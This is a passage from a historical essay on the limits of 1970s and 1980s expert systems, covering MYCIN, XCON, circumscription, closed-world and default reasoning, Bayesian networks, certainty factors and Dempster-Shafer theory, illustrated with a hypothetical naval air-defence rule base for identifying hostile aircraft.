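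The Red Agent always produced an answer because some position was always nearest, however remote the resemblance. A designer could have set a maximum distance beyond which the program had to request help. This would have caught extreme values on the fifteen scales, but not a development that no scale measured. Davis reports that the program persuaded observers that a machine could make decisions "rapidly and plausibly", but plausible decisions can mislead when nobody can tell which of them rest on a close match.

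### Exceptions without end

AI researchers use the term "qualification problem" for the fact that no finite list of conditions can guarantee that a practical rule holds. Rule 1 could count silence towards "hostile" unless there is a thunderstorm on the aircraft's published route, but an attacker could then use the storm as cover, so that exception would need its own exception. Other airliners will be off course because of an engine fire, a sick pilot or a navigation error, and the rule would have to allow for those too.

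McCarthy's *Missionaries and Cannibals* (1980) illustrates this problem with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a man who proposes walking to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. When bridges are ruled out, he suggests a helicopter. When shown the proper solution, he objects that the boat may leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster may swallow it. These objections are silly, but no wording of the puzzle excludes them all.

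McCarthy's remedy was a method of reasoning he called circumscription. The program stores the rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and assumes that nothing does unless the known facts imply otherwise. If someone reports a leak, the program withdraws its conclusion that the boat can cross. McCarthy's *Common Sense Reasoning* (1984) applies the method to birds, which can fly unless they are penguins, ostriches or birds that have lost certain feathers. People can add exceptions, and exceptions to those, without rewriting the earlier statements.

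This helps whoever maintains the rules, but it doesn't tell the program about an exception that nobody has entered. McCarthy acknowledged this limit. He wrote that circumscription works as a rule of inference in a puzzle, but in life it is only "a rule of conjecture". Someone on a real riverbank would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis and perhaps go and look.

He also doubted that probabilities would solve the problem, because people interpret a situation in the normal way before they think of sea monsters, let alone estimate how likely they are. He seems mostly right. A designer can reserve some probability for "something else", which at least keeps the system from being certain, but that category doesn't specify what the something is or what evidence would reveal it.

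Exceptions the rules did not foresee matter more when an enemy is producing them. In peacetime, a list of the twenty most common reasons for a silent transponder might cover nearly every innocent aircraft, and human watch officers work from incomplete lists too. An enemy, however, looks for the case that is not on the list.

### Getting the rules out of the experts

Developers also had to obtain the ordinary rules before they could deal with exceptions. Usually, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote rules, tested them on the specialist and revised them. In Davis's unflattering description, the engineer "finds himself a tame expert, bleeds the expert dry of rules" and polishes the result. Davis was enthusiastic about AI, but he thought the method neglected theory and assumed problems that were not too large or complex, an assumption that RAND's war game did not meet.

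The Army tried the method on a problem about as large as the one DARPA had in mind. *Artificial intelligence*, an Army study project, describes an expert system for planning the operations of a corps, a formation of several divisions. Computer scientists asked students at the Army War College how they made such plans and turned the answers into rules. According to the study, the finished system might contain as many as 50,000 rules.

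Software helped generate rules in some fields. A meeting note declassified by the CIA describes a semi-automated rule generator that a Navy laboratory used to find faults in electronic circuits. It was built to ease knowledge acquisition, which the note treats as a typical bottleneck. Circuits are a far easier subject than a hostile fleet because engineers design them and can say how each part should behave.

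### Whether experts follow rules at all

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher there, thought these interviews had a more basic problem. *Mind over Machine* (1986), their book, argues that expertise does not consist of rules. It describes a five-stage model of skill that the brothers had developed in research for the US Air Force. A novice follows rules that ignore context, as when a learner driver changes gear at a fixed speed. With experience people rely less on rules, and an expert recognises a situation as similar to earlier ones and acts without working anything out. On this account, an expert who has to state rules falls back on what beginners learn, and a program built from those rules will be competent at best.

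The brothers supported this with a small experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This is decent evidence that a strong player can play well without conscious analysis. But the experiment tested only one player, and it can't rule out that his brain was applying rules he was unaware of.

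MYCIN's scores count against the prediction that rule-based programs will never match experts. XCON, the program that configured Digital Equipment's computers, is a weaker counterexample, because the Dreyfus brothers accepted that human configurers also worked step by step. The brothers also tended to assume that a machine without an expert's intuition could not match the expert. IBM's Deep Blue was a counterexample in chess. It beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mainly by searching some 200 million positions a second. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no rules of strategy from human players.

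The Dreyfuses were therefore largely right that interviews miss much of what experts can do, but wrong to the extent that they took this as a limit on computers. The case against DARPA's carrier system depends only on the first claim. Even if all expertise consists of rules, a rule base will fail in the same situations when the expert can't state those rules in advance.

### What upkeep cost Digital Equipment

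DARPA expected officers to update the rules as the enemy changed tactics. The best evidence of what that involves comes from XCON, one of the few expert systems that stayed in use for a long time. In *An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems Technology*, a review for the US Air Force, Martin (1986) counted only nine commercial systems in a catalogue of 179. More than half of the 179 were research prototypes, whose builders had little chance to learn about maintenance.

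According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, XCON had about 750 rules when Carnegie Mellon University delivered it to Digital in 1980. Digital's engineers needed about a year, and much help from the university, before they could maintain it themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500. Polit, who worked at Digital, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital eventually gave its maintainers a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. DARPA's picture of an officer adjusting a rule in the field suggests less training than that.

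The rules also went out of date quickly. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of XCON's product knowledge changed every year. By some estimates the program reached 6,000 rules. No one could master them all, so Digital divided them into modules and let maintainers specialise.

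If DARPA's 20,000 naval rules had changed at the same rate, the Navy would have had to revise 8,000 to 10,000 a year, or more than twenty a day. At the $1,000 a rule quoted by the Defense Science Board's task force, this would have cost $8 million to $10 million a year. The Navy could have afforded that, but finding out which rules to change would have been harder. Digital could find out what was new because it designed the computers that XCON configured, whereas the Navy could not expect an enemy to announce its new tactics.

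Digital also got many corrections from ordinary use. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 and reached an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent. At those rates, 80,000 orders would include 1,600 to 4,000 mistakes, and a part that doesn't fit in a cabinet is easy to notice. By contrast, a fleet might fight a handful of battles in a decade, and its staff could disagree for years about whether the computer's advice had been wrong.

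Wright and colleagues at AT&T found a better way to organise such knowledge. Their program, PROSE, stored descriptions of telephone equipment separately from the procedures that used them. It could use the same descriptions to generate an order or check one that a customer had written, which overcomes part of McCarthy's objection to rules. PROSE also detected many contradictions by comparing the descriptions with each other, but this method could not reveal a fact that everyone had left out.

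### Attempts at a cure

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc at an industry research consortium in Texas to write down the common sense that other programs lacked. His staff entered statements by hand in a logical language, for example that people die only once. They soon had to divide the statements into "microtheories", each with its own assumptions, because what holds in one context can be false in another. This was a sensible response to the qualification problem, but the program now also had to select the right context.

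By 2017 Cyc had taken well over 1,000 person-years and held about 24.5 million rules and assertions, more than a thousand times the 20,000 rules DARPA had planned for the carrier. Companies and government agencies used it for particular jobs, but it did not become a general store of common sense that would keep other programs from being brittle. Software eventually gained broad everyday knowledge through language models trained on text. Cyc's record shows that 20,000 rules were nowhere near enough for the background knowledge a commander takes for granted, though it doesn't prove that the approach was impossible.

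John Holland of the University of Michigan wanted programs to find their own rules. His learning classifier systems describe a situation as a string of ones and zeros. Each rule has a pattern to match and an action to take, and rules that match compete to act. When an action succeeds, the program strengthens the rule that produced it and passes some of the credit back to the earlier rules that led to it. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, then replaces weak rules with new combinations of strong ones.

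The method produced some good results. In 1983 David Goldberg, a student of Holland's, trained such a system to run a simulated gas pipeline and detect leaks. Robert Smith and colleagues later used one to discover manoeuvres for the X-31, an experimental fighter, in simulated combat. But when success depended on a long chain of actions, these systems often failed to credit the right rules, and researchers spent years improving how they assigned credit.

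Learning would not have saved the airliner. Suppose the string has four digits, recording whether the aircraft is closing, has answered IFF, is on a published route and is within 50 km. The airliner and the bomber are both 1001, so any rule that matches one also matches the other, however long the system trains. McCarthy had made the general point when answering a question after his lecture. He said that a program must be able to represent a change in behaviour before it can learn it. A system with more digits could do better, but it would still need thousands of attacks and false alarms to learn from. Those would have to come from simulated battles, as in General Cushman's plan for training officers, and the simulations would leave out whatever their designers had failed to foresee.

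DARPA returned to the problem after the Strategic Computing Program ended. Fikes and Garvey write that building large knowledge bases had become a serious bottleneck, which researchers tried to ease by reusing old knowledge and dividing the work among teams. In the late 1990s, DARPA's High Performance Knowledge Bases programme had teams build knowledge bases quickly for military problems. One task was to work out how an enemy unit could get past a destroyed bridge. A study of the programme's first year found that existing knowledge sped up the work, though some kinds helped much more than others.

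Its successor, Rapid Knowledge Formation, developed tools that let specialists enter what they knew without a knowledge engineer. Biologists with no training in logic used them to encode material from a cell-biology textbook. This made rules easier to collect, but the specialists still had to think of the exceptions themselves.

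## How expert systems handled missing information

An expert system can also fail when its rules mention the right fact but nobody has supplied it. Programs of the 1970s and 1980s dealt with this by skipping the rule, asking the user for the fact, filling in a usual value, or treating the fact as false. Whether a method is safe depends largely on why the fact is missing.

### Skipping the rule, or asking

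Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* explains what MYCIN did when a rule needed a value it did not have. For a laboratory result, MYCIN asked the doctor first and tried to infer the value from other rules only if the doctor did not know. For a matter of judgement, such as whether an organism was merely a contaminant, it tried its rules first. The doctor could always answer UNKNOWN, and if MYCIN still had no value, it ignored the rule.

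Doctors could also give MYCIN partial answers. A doctor answering a question about whether an organism grew in clumps, chains or pairs could enter 6 for clumps, 3 for chains and -8 for pairs, on a scale from -10 to 10. Shortliffe points out that such an answer is much more informative than UNKNOWN.

This works well in a hospital because the doctor is at the keyboard and can often order another test, and because nobody is deliberately keeping particular results from the doctor.

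On the carrier, skipping a rule can bias the result. Suppose the ship loses the data link that supplies the published air routes. Rule 2, which counts 0.6 against "hostile" for an aircraft on a route, can't fire without that data. Rule 1 still fires because it needs only the ship's own radar and IFF equipment, so belief in "hostile" stays at 0.8 even for an airliner on a published route. Much of the evidence that clears an aircraft comes from outside the ship, from flight plans, air traffic control or other vessels. Even when every rule works as written, a system like this therefore becomes more likely to rate harmless aircraft as hostile when it loses communications.

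Missing information is also harder to get at sea, because someone might have to send a fighter to look, and an aircraft flying at 800 km/h covers 40 km in three minutes.

STAMMER2, an experimental Navy program that assessed the situation around a ship, could wait for a missing fact. Ferranti's *Evaluation of the Artificial Intelligence Program STAMMER2 in the Tactical Situation Assessment* (1981) describes how the program stored the unfinished part of a rule as a "suspension", together with whatever it had already matched. When new data arrived, it revived the suspensions that could use them. A simpler interpreter would have discarded the partial work and tried the whole rule again later. Suspension suited a ship, where reports often arrived out of order. But a suspended rule contributes nothing to the assessment until the missing fact arrives, and some facts never arrive.

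### Treating the unknown as false

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter named the practice of treating whatever is not known to be true as false the "closed-world assumption". *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter 1977) illustrates it with an airline's database. If no entry shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, the user concludes that it doesn't. This saves much storage, because the connections an airline does not offer far outnumber those it does. *Negation as Failure* (Clark 1978) gave logic programs a similar rule, which lets them infer "not P" if every possible proof of P fails.

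Reiter acknowledged that the convention "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented". An airline has that knowledge because it decides which flights exist, and a manufacturer has it for its own parts catalogue. A hospital often lacks it, since a chart with no penicillin allergy on it may mean either that the patient has none or that nobody asked.

MYCIN let its rule-writers choose how to treat missing information. One kind of test succeeded when there was little or no evidence for a value, so it treated a lack of evidence much like evidence against the value. Another kind succeeded only when there was evidence against the value.

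In a battle, the list of enemy submarines contains only those that somebody has found. A competent officer knows that there may be others, but a program can treat missing information as evidence because of the way it records facts. "No IFF reply" might mean that the ship queried the aircraft and received no reply, that the ship's interrogator (the device that sends the query) was broken, or that nobody sent a query. If working memory has one entry for all three, Rule 1 will treat a fault on the ship as evidence about the aircraft.

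Reiter also showed that the assumption can produce contradictions. Suppose a reliable report says that one of two ships, A or B, fired a missile. The program cannot prove that A fired, so it concludes that A did not. It concludes the same about B, and together the two conclusions contradict the report. Reiter proved that this cannot happen if a consistent database contains only Horn clauses, which in practice are mostly plain facts and rules of the form "if X and Y, then Z". But such a database cannot store "A or B fired", and much military intelligence takes that form.

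Armed forces sometimes give orders that make the closed-world assumption true. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), describes missile zones from which commanders excluded all friendly aircraft, so that crews could treat anything inside as hostile. Friendly pilots crossed through undefended corridors, which commanders had to move often because the enemy could find them by watching the traffic.

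This works only while pilots keep to the rules. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots violated the Army's air-defence areas many times. The Patriot missile batteries shot down no friendly aircraft because they had standing orders not to fire on aircraft at all. They also contributed almost nothing to defence against aircraft.

### How much a missing reply should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a more careful way to interpret a missing reply. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 10% of the unidentified aircraft approaching the carrier are hostile and the rest are civil. The ship gets no IFF reply from 95% of the hostile aircraft and 5% of the civil ones. The probability that a silent aircraft is hostile is then:

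(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.14 ≈ 0.68

Now suppose that the ship's interrogator fails 30% of the time, whatever kind of aircraft is out there. A hostile aircraft will seem silent with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.965, and a civil one with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335. The same silence now gives:

(0.1 × 0.965) / (0.1 × 0.965 + 0.9 × 0.335) = 0.0965 / 0.398 ≈ 0.24

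The change is easier to see in a count of 1,000 approaching aircraft:

| Aircraft | Hostile | Civil | Share hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Silent, if the interrogator always works | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| Silent, if it fails 30% of the time | 96.5 | 301.5 | 24% |

The unreliable interrogator hardly changes the number of silent attackers, but it adds more than 250 silent airliners. If the interrogator fails that often, a program that reports 0.68 misleads the commander even though its arithmetic is correct, because its model leaves out interrogator failure as a reason for a missing reply. Better data about aircraft would not correct the error. Rule 1 has the same defect, since it assigns 0.8 whatever caused the silence.

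The probability that a silent aircraft is hostile also depends heavily on how common attackers are. With a perfect interrogator, it is 0.95 if half the approaching aircraft are hostile, but only 0.16 if 1% are. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* makes the same point without the arithmetic. Where the United States has overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft is probably friendly, so a missing reply would probably not justify firing. The chapter adds that few American allies used the Mark XII, the standard American IFF system of the time. A military-history wiki on Fandom lists other innocent explanations for a missing reply, including battle damage and wrong encryption keys.

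### A million situations, or three billion

Missing facts also multiply the number of situations a system may have to handle. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about 1 million. If each fact may also be unknown, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. These totals alone do not show that the critics were right or that no team could write enough rules.

An expert system doesn't need a separate rule for every combination of facts, because one rule can cover many combinations. Rule 1 depends on only two of the twenty facts, so it applies to a quarter of the million combinations. The 1975 version of MYCIN had 200 rules and 65 clinical parameters. Even if each parameter had only two possible values, they could combine in about 37 billion billion ways. Yet with fewer than 500 rules, MYCIN later scored as well as specialists.

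MYCIN managed this because most facts about a patient have no bearing on most of its conclusions. The approach fails when the rules leave out a fact that does matter. Shortliffe acknowledged this risk, calling it "a dubious assumption" that MYCIN's parameters included everything clinically relevant. On the carrier, Rule 1 covers a quarter of a million situations, including the damaged helicopter and the airliner struck by lightning. That count is a measure of how much designers rely on facts being irrelevant, but only someone who knows the subject can judge whether those facts are irrelevant.

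### Assuming the usual

By the late 1970s, researchers were working out the logic of a more flexible method called default reasoning, which assumes the usual value of a fact unless there is information to the contrary. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* gives the example of a travel program that assumes a customer lives in Palo Alto. The program may assume this only after every attempt to deduce the customer's home town has failed, not merely because no home town is on file. If it has a rule that people live where their employer is located, it must try that rule first. Reiter treats the closed-world assumption as one kind of default, in which the assumed answer is always "false".

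Like McCarthy's circumscription, defaults let a program apply a rule without first ruling out every exception. They can also deal with change. Painting a box does not move the cube next to it, but a program using ordinary logic needs a separate statement saying so, and another for everything else that painting does not affect. Reiter describes Erik Sandewall's proposal to assume that an action leaves each fact unchanged unless the program can deduce otherwise. This is reasonable in a laboratory where only one robot moves things, but at sea the program would assume that an enemy destroyer was still wherever somebody last saw it. A designer could make old sightings expire, but would need some idea of how far the destroyer might have gone.

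Someone still has to choose the usual value and list the exceptions. Reiter's defaults also don't record how likely they are to be true, so the travel program assumes Palo Alto whether 99% of its customers live there or 40%. That may be good enough for booking flights. On the carrier, with the invented figures above, a default of "civil" would be right for 90% of approaching aircraft but would let every attacker through, while a default of "hostile" would catch the attackers but put 900 airliners at risk. The choice depends on how bad each mistake would be, which the logic of defaults doesn't represent.

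### Judea Pearl's networks

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned to probability. Pearl (1986) described the knowledge behind human inference as mostly "subjective, uncertain and incomplete" and looked for a way to calculate with it. His book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) set out the theory and methods.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain fact and each arrow for a direct influence. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the facts that influence it. In the carrier example, "hostile" and "interrogator working" would each have an arrow to "reply received". When a fact is missing, the program uses all its possible values, weighted by their probability, instead of skipping the fact or assuming a default.

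The figure of 0.24 is a weighted average of two cases. After a silence, there is about a 75% chance that the interrogator has failed, in which case the silence carries no information and the probability of "hostile" stays at its original 0.1. In the remaining 25% of cases, the interrogator is working and the probability is 0.68.

Such a network can also use evidence in ways that are awkward for separate rules. Suppose that interrogator failures last for several minutes, and the ship queries one of its own tanker aircraft, which normally answers 95% of the time. The tanker doesn't answer either, so a broken interrogator now looks very likely. The probability that the unidentified aircraft is hostile drops from 0.24 to about 0.11, although nobody has learned anything new about that aircraft. Researchers call this pattern "explaining away". Rule 1 would still contribute its 0.8 unless a specialist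 had written another rule about tankers.

Networks also need fewer probabilities. A complete table of probabilities for twenty yes-or-no facts has more than a million entries. If no fact depends directly on more than three others, a network needs at most 20 × 8 = 160 numbers. Somebody still has to supply those numbers and decide which dependencies to leave out.

Designers of a network must also think of the possible causes of silence. The network gives 0.24 only because someone included the possibility of a broken interrogator. Unlike a rule base, however, it can allow for causes that nobody has named. If the figure of 5% for silent civil aircraft comes from long observation, it already includes those with lightning damage or careless pilots. The figure remains accurate as long as such things happen about as often as before, which is a risky assumption at the start of a war.

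Probability became central to AI research, but companies went on using rule-based programs. Edge, a science website, therefore slightly overstates the change when it writes that Bayesian networks "completely overshadowed" the earlier rule-based approaches within a few years. The critics of 1984 and 1985 could not judge Bayesian networks, which were still being developed. The success of these networks supports DARPA's expectation that researchers would find better ways to reason from "errorful and incomplete data". However, the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, helped fund Pearl's 1986 paper.

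### Gaps that an enemy creates

An airborne radar can sometimes follow an aircraft from the moment it leaves an enemy airfield. If the aircraft flies behind a mountain, the radar may lose it, and when an echo reappears the operator cannot be sure where it came from. The pilot may have taken that route because of the weather, or to break the track. The gap in the data should be weighed differently depending on the pilot's reason, but it looks the same in both cases.

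Engineers can measure how often data go missing by chance. If they test an interrogator a thousand times in peacetime, the failure rate they find will probably still be roughly right a month later, but an enemy who controls the rate can change it overnight.

Suppose that in peacetime 80% of hostile aircraft approach with their radars on, and that civil aircraft never carry radars of that type. An aircraft has not answered a working IFF interrogator, and the probability that it is hostile is 0.68. The ship then listens for an enemy radar and hears nothing. If the radar and the transponder are otherwise unrelated, a program that applies Bayes' rule with the peacetime rate lowers the probability to 0.30. But if the enemy has ordered 95% of its attacking pilots to keep their radars off, the correct probability is 0.67.

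Human analysts make this mistake too. In late November 1941, US Navy intelligence stopped hearing radio traffic from Japan's main aircraft carriers. Earlier that year, such silences had meant the carriers were in home waters, so the analysts assumed they were there again when they were actually on their way to Pearl Harbor.

A network can include a node for deliberate concealment, which improves on treating every gap as an accident. But peacetime records cannot supply the probability of concealment. If the designers can say only that between 20% and 95% of attackers will switch off their radars, the program should report a range from 0.30 to 0.67. A range is less convenient for a commander than a single number, but it shows how much the result depends on a guess about the enemy.

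Some gaps in information come from heavy network traffic rather than from accident or intent. According to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, Patriot batteries could not positively identify hostile aircraft and depended on higher headquarters to do so. In a large battle, the many possible targets could generate enough traffic to saturate the data networks and delay the identifications. A failure rate measured when traffic was light would therefore be too low for a large battle.

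The chapter also recommends keeping identification methods strictly secret so that an enemy cannot hide the features that identify its aircraft. The United States therefore could not share the methods with all of its allies. In the Gulf War, some of those allies may have been flying the same types of aircraft as the enemy.

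## How expert systems handled contradictory reports

Battlefield reports can contradict each other as well as go missing. One escort ship might report an aircraft as hostile while another reports it as civil. This would be disastrous in classical logic, where a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose a program accepts both "the aircraft is hostile" and "the aircraft is not hostile". From the first, it can infer "the aircraft is hostile or the carrier is in Kansas", because an "or" statement is true if either half is. Since it has also accepted that the aircraft is not hostile, it can then infer that the carrier is in Kansas.

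An expert system avoids this because its inference engine draws only the conclusions that someone has written rules for. Both reports can stay in working memory while the program goes on assessing submarines and the weather. Conclusions that do not depend on the contradiction remain useful, as Johan de Kleer pointed out in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986). But with both reports in memory, the program's answer may depend on the order in which its rules fire.

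Suppose a silent aircraft is 40 km from the carrier and approaching along a published air route. Rule 1 counts 0.8 for "hostile", and Rule 2 counts 0.7 against, which a specialist has raised from the usual 0.6. Together the two rules leave belief at 0.33, below the 0.4 that Rule 3 needs for an alert. The engine raises no alert if it fires Rules 1 and 2 first, but if it fires Rule 1 and then Rule 3, it alerts the commander at 0.8 before Rule 2 can lower the belief. A designer can make Rule 3 wait for the other two, but in a system with 20,000 rules somebody has to find every case like this.

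### Combining certainty factors

When two rules bore on the same hypothesis, MYCIN combined their certainty factors, x and y, as follows:

- If both are positive, the result is x + y - xy.
- If both are negative, it is x + y + xy.
- If they have opposite signs, it is (x + y) / (1 - m), where m is the smaller of the two numbers without its sign.

With Rule 2 back at its normal weight, the aircraft on the air route gets a factor of (0.8 - 0.6) / (1 - 0.6) = 0.5. A single report with a factor of 0.5 would give the same result. If two strong sources disagree, somebody should find out which is wrong, whereas a single weak report is a reason to look for more evidence. An officer who asks for an explanation can still see that both rules fired, but Rule 3 and any later rule use only the 0.5.

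*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, explains that the program originally totalled the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately, then subtracted the total against from the total in favour. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total in favour to 0.999. A single contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199, just below the 0.2 MYCIN needed to act on a hypothesis. This occasionally led to wrong conclusions, so in about 1977 the developers adopted the formula described above. For the same evidence it gives 0.995, so the contrary rule barely lowers the result.

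On the carrier, the old method would give 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2, which is too low to trigger an alarm, while the new one gives 0.5, which triggers it. Whether the commander is alerted therefore depends on a formula that MYCIN's developers changed to improve medical advice.

In medicine, the exact certainty factors had little effect on treatment. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, who worked on MYCIN, reran ten meningitis cases with the factors in its rules rounded to coarser and coarser scales. Even when every factor had to be 0, 0.5 or 1, the program recommended the same treatment in seven of the ten cases, although its list of likely organisms changed in nine. The developers thought the treatment probably stayed the same because one drug often works against many organisms. A doctor can therefore treat a patient for two competing diagnoses at once, but a commander has to choose between shooting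 an aircraft down and letting it pass.

Some of MYCIN's factors also mixed likelihood with danger. For burned patients, the developers gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, an often fatal bacterium, so that the program would not miss it. If a naval specialist did the same for bombers, a high value for "hostile" could mean either that an attack was likely or that missing one would be very dangerous.

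### What the numbers would have to mean

David Heckerman, a computer scientist at Stanford, examined whether certainty factors made sense as probabilities. MYCIN's developers had originally defined a positive factor as the fraction of the remaining distance to certainty that the evidence moves belief, and a negative factor as the fraction of the distance to zero. Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1986) shows that under this definition the order of the evidence matters. If belief starts at 0.4, a report with a factor of 0.7 followed by one with a factor of -0.5 brings it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the same reports bring it to 0.76. MYCIN's formulas give the same result in either order, so they are inconsistent with that definition.

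Heckerman found another definition, based on the likelihood ratio, that does fit the formulas. This ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A factor of 0.8 corresponds to a ratio of 5, and a factor of -0.6 to a ratio of 0.4. Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios to give 2, which converts back to a factor of 0.5. MYCIN's formula for combining two reports therefore agrees exactly with Bayes' rule, under certain assumptions.

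The factor of 0.5 also doesn't include the probability that an aircraft is hostile before the reports arrive. If 10% of approaching aircraft are hostile, the odds before the reports are 1 to 9. A ratio of 2 changes them to 2 to 9, or a probability of 18%. If half are hostile, the same reports give 67%. Rule 3 sounds the alarm in both cases because it compares the factor, which measures a change in belief, with a fixed threshold.

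### Two reports from one source

The agreement with Bayes' rule depends on the reports being conditionally independent, meaning that if someone already knows whether the aircraft is hostile, one report doesn't help them predict the other.

Suppose two escorts each send a report that counts 0.8 for "hostile". The formula gives 0.8 + 0.8 - 0.64 = 0.96. If 10% of approaching aircraft are hostile, that corresponds to a 74% probability that this one is. But if both escorts are passing on a track from the same radar aircraft, the second report adds no evidence, and the correct probability is 36%. An engine that never fires a rule twice on the same facts will still make this error, because it treats messages from different senders as separate facts.

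In a later article, *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman gives an example from news coverage of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Radio, television and newspapers all report that thousands of people have died. This seems to be strong evidence until somebody learns that all three took the story from the same telephone interview, but certainty factors produce the same result whether or not the reports share a source.

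Many weak reports can be as misleading as two strong ones. Twenty reports with a certainty factor of only 0.1 each combine to 0.88. Mitch Model noticed how quickly the total approaches 1 while studying the use of certainty factors in HASP/SIAP, a program that interpreted underwater sound to track ships. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* says this was never a serious problem in MYCIN's field, partly because most of MYCIN's conclusions came from a single rule. A fleet is more exposed to it because its ships constantly relay each other's reports.

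Clancey raised a related objection in a 1976 e-mail to his colleagues. He worried that rules based on many small observations would add up evidence that made no sense together. A doctor looking at the whole case might say, "Hey, wait a minute, these 6 clauses can't appear together", and ask why the patient had received a particular drug. Victor Yu, the doctor writing the meningitis rules, replied that he had separated the observations because he believed they were independent. That assumption may have been reasonable for meningitis, but the formula includes no test for independence.

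The assumption that clues are independent is even harder to satisfy in aircraft identification. Heckerman considers a program that uses an aircraft's speed, size and heat plume to choose among many types. These clues may be independent for any single type, such as a particular bomber. But the aircraft that are not that bomber include both small fighters and large airliners, so within that group speed helps to predict size. He concludes that the independence certainty factors require is essentially impossible when there are more than two possible types.

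### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's counterexample

The mathematicians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory that distinguishes conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. Each source divides a total support of 1 among sets of possibilities. A radar that can recognise a large aircraft but not its type might give 0.7 to "bomber or airliner" and the remaining 0.3 to the set of all possibilities, meaning "don't know". Zadeh (1986) wrote in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* that the theory had attracted considerable attention in AI as a promising way to handle uncertainty in expert systems.

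Dempster's rule combines two sources in four steps:

1. Pair each set that one source supports with each set that the other supports, and multiply their support.
2. Give each product to whatever the two sets have in common. "Bomber or airliner" and "bomber or decoy" have "bomber" in common.
3. Discard the product if the sets have nothing in common.
4. Divide the remaining products by their total, so that they again add up to 1.

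Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had founded fuzzy logic, published a counterexample in 1984. In a naval version of it, sensor A gives 0.99 to "bomber" and 0.01 to "decoy", while sensor B gives 0.99 to "airliner" and 0.01 to "decoy". The rule produces four products:

| Sensor A | Sensor B | Product | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber, 0.99 | Airliner, 0.99 | 0.9801 | Nothing |
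| Bomber, 0.99 | Decoy, 0.01 | 0.0099 | Nothing |
| Decoy, 0.01 | Airliner, 0.99 | 0.0099 | Nothing |
| Decoy, 0.01 | Decoy, 0.01 | 0.0001 | Decoy |

The rule keeps only the last product, 0.0001, and discards the other 99.99% of the support. Dividing 0.0001 by itself gives 1, so the result is certainty that the aircraft is a decoy, even though both sensor reports gave that possibility very little support.

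Shafer replied that this is correct if both sensors are perfectly reliable. Sensor A gives no support to "airliner" and sensor B gives none to "bomber", so only "decoy" is left. Cohen's *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions* (1985), an Army-funded paper on interpreting aerial photographs, adds that Bayes' rule gives the same result if the numbers are likelihoods. The result depends heavily on the zeros. If each sensor moves 0.001 of its support from the possibility it rated highest to the one it had excluded, "bomber" and "airliner" get about 0.48 each and "decoy" falls to 0.05.

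Shafer's own remedy was to discount the sources. As *Analysis and Extension of the Evidential Reasoning Algorithm* (2019) explains, the method multiplies all of a source's support by its reliability and transfers the rest to "don't know". With 10% doubt, sensor A gives 0.891 to "bomber", 0.009 to "decoy" and 0.1 to "don't know". The results depend on the amount of doubt:

| Doubt in A and B | Bomber | Airliner | Decoy | Don't know |
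|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1% and 2% | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% each | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 29% and 30% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.17 |

Discounting fixes the problem in this example, but Cohen found the result disturbingly sensitive to small amounts of doubt. Raising the doubt from zero to 1% and 2% changes the answer completely. In that row, "bomber" also gets twice as much support as "airliner" because of a one-percentage-point difference in reliability that no navy could measure.

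Cohen also objected that Shafer's method requires the user to judge a source's reliability without considering what it reports. People normally trust two witnesses less when they contradict each other. *DSmT*, which defends a rival method, criticizes a similar proposal for the opposite reason, arguing that a conflict does not show that the sources are unreliable. It also argues that setting the doubt at 20% rather than 15% is arbitrary. The objection to the percentage is fair, but if one sensor reports a bomber with near certainty and the other an airliner, at least one is wrong about this aircraft, however good its record.

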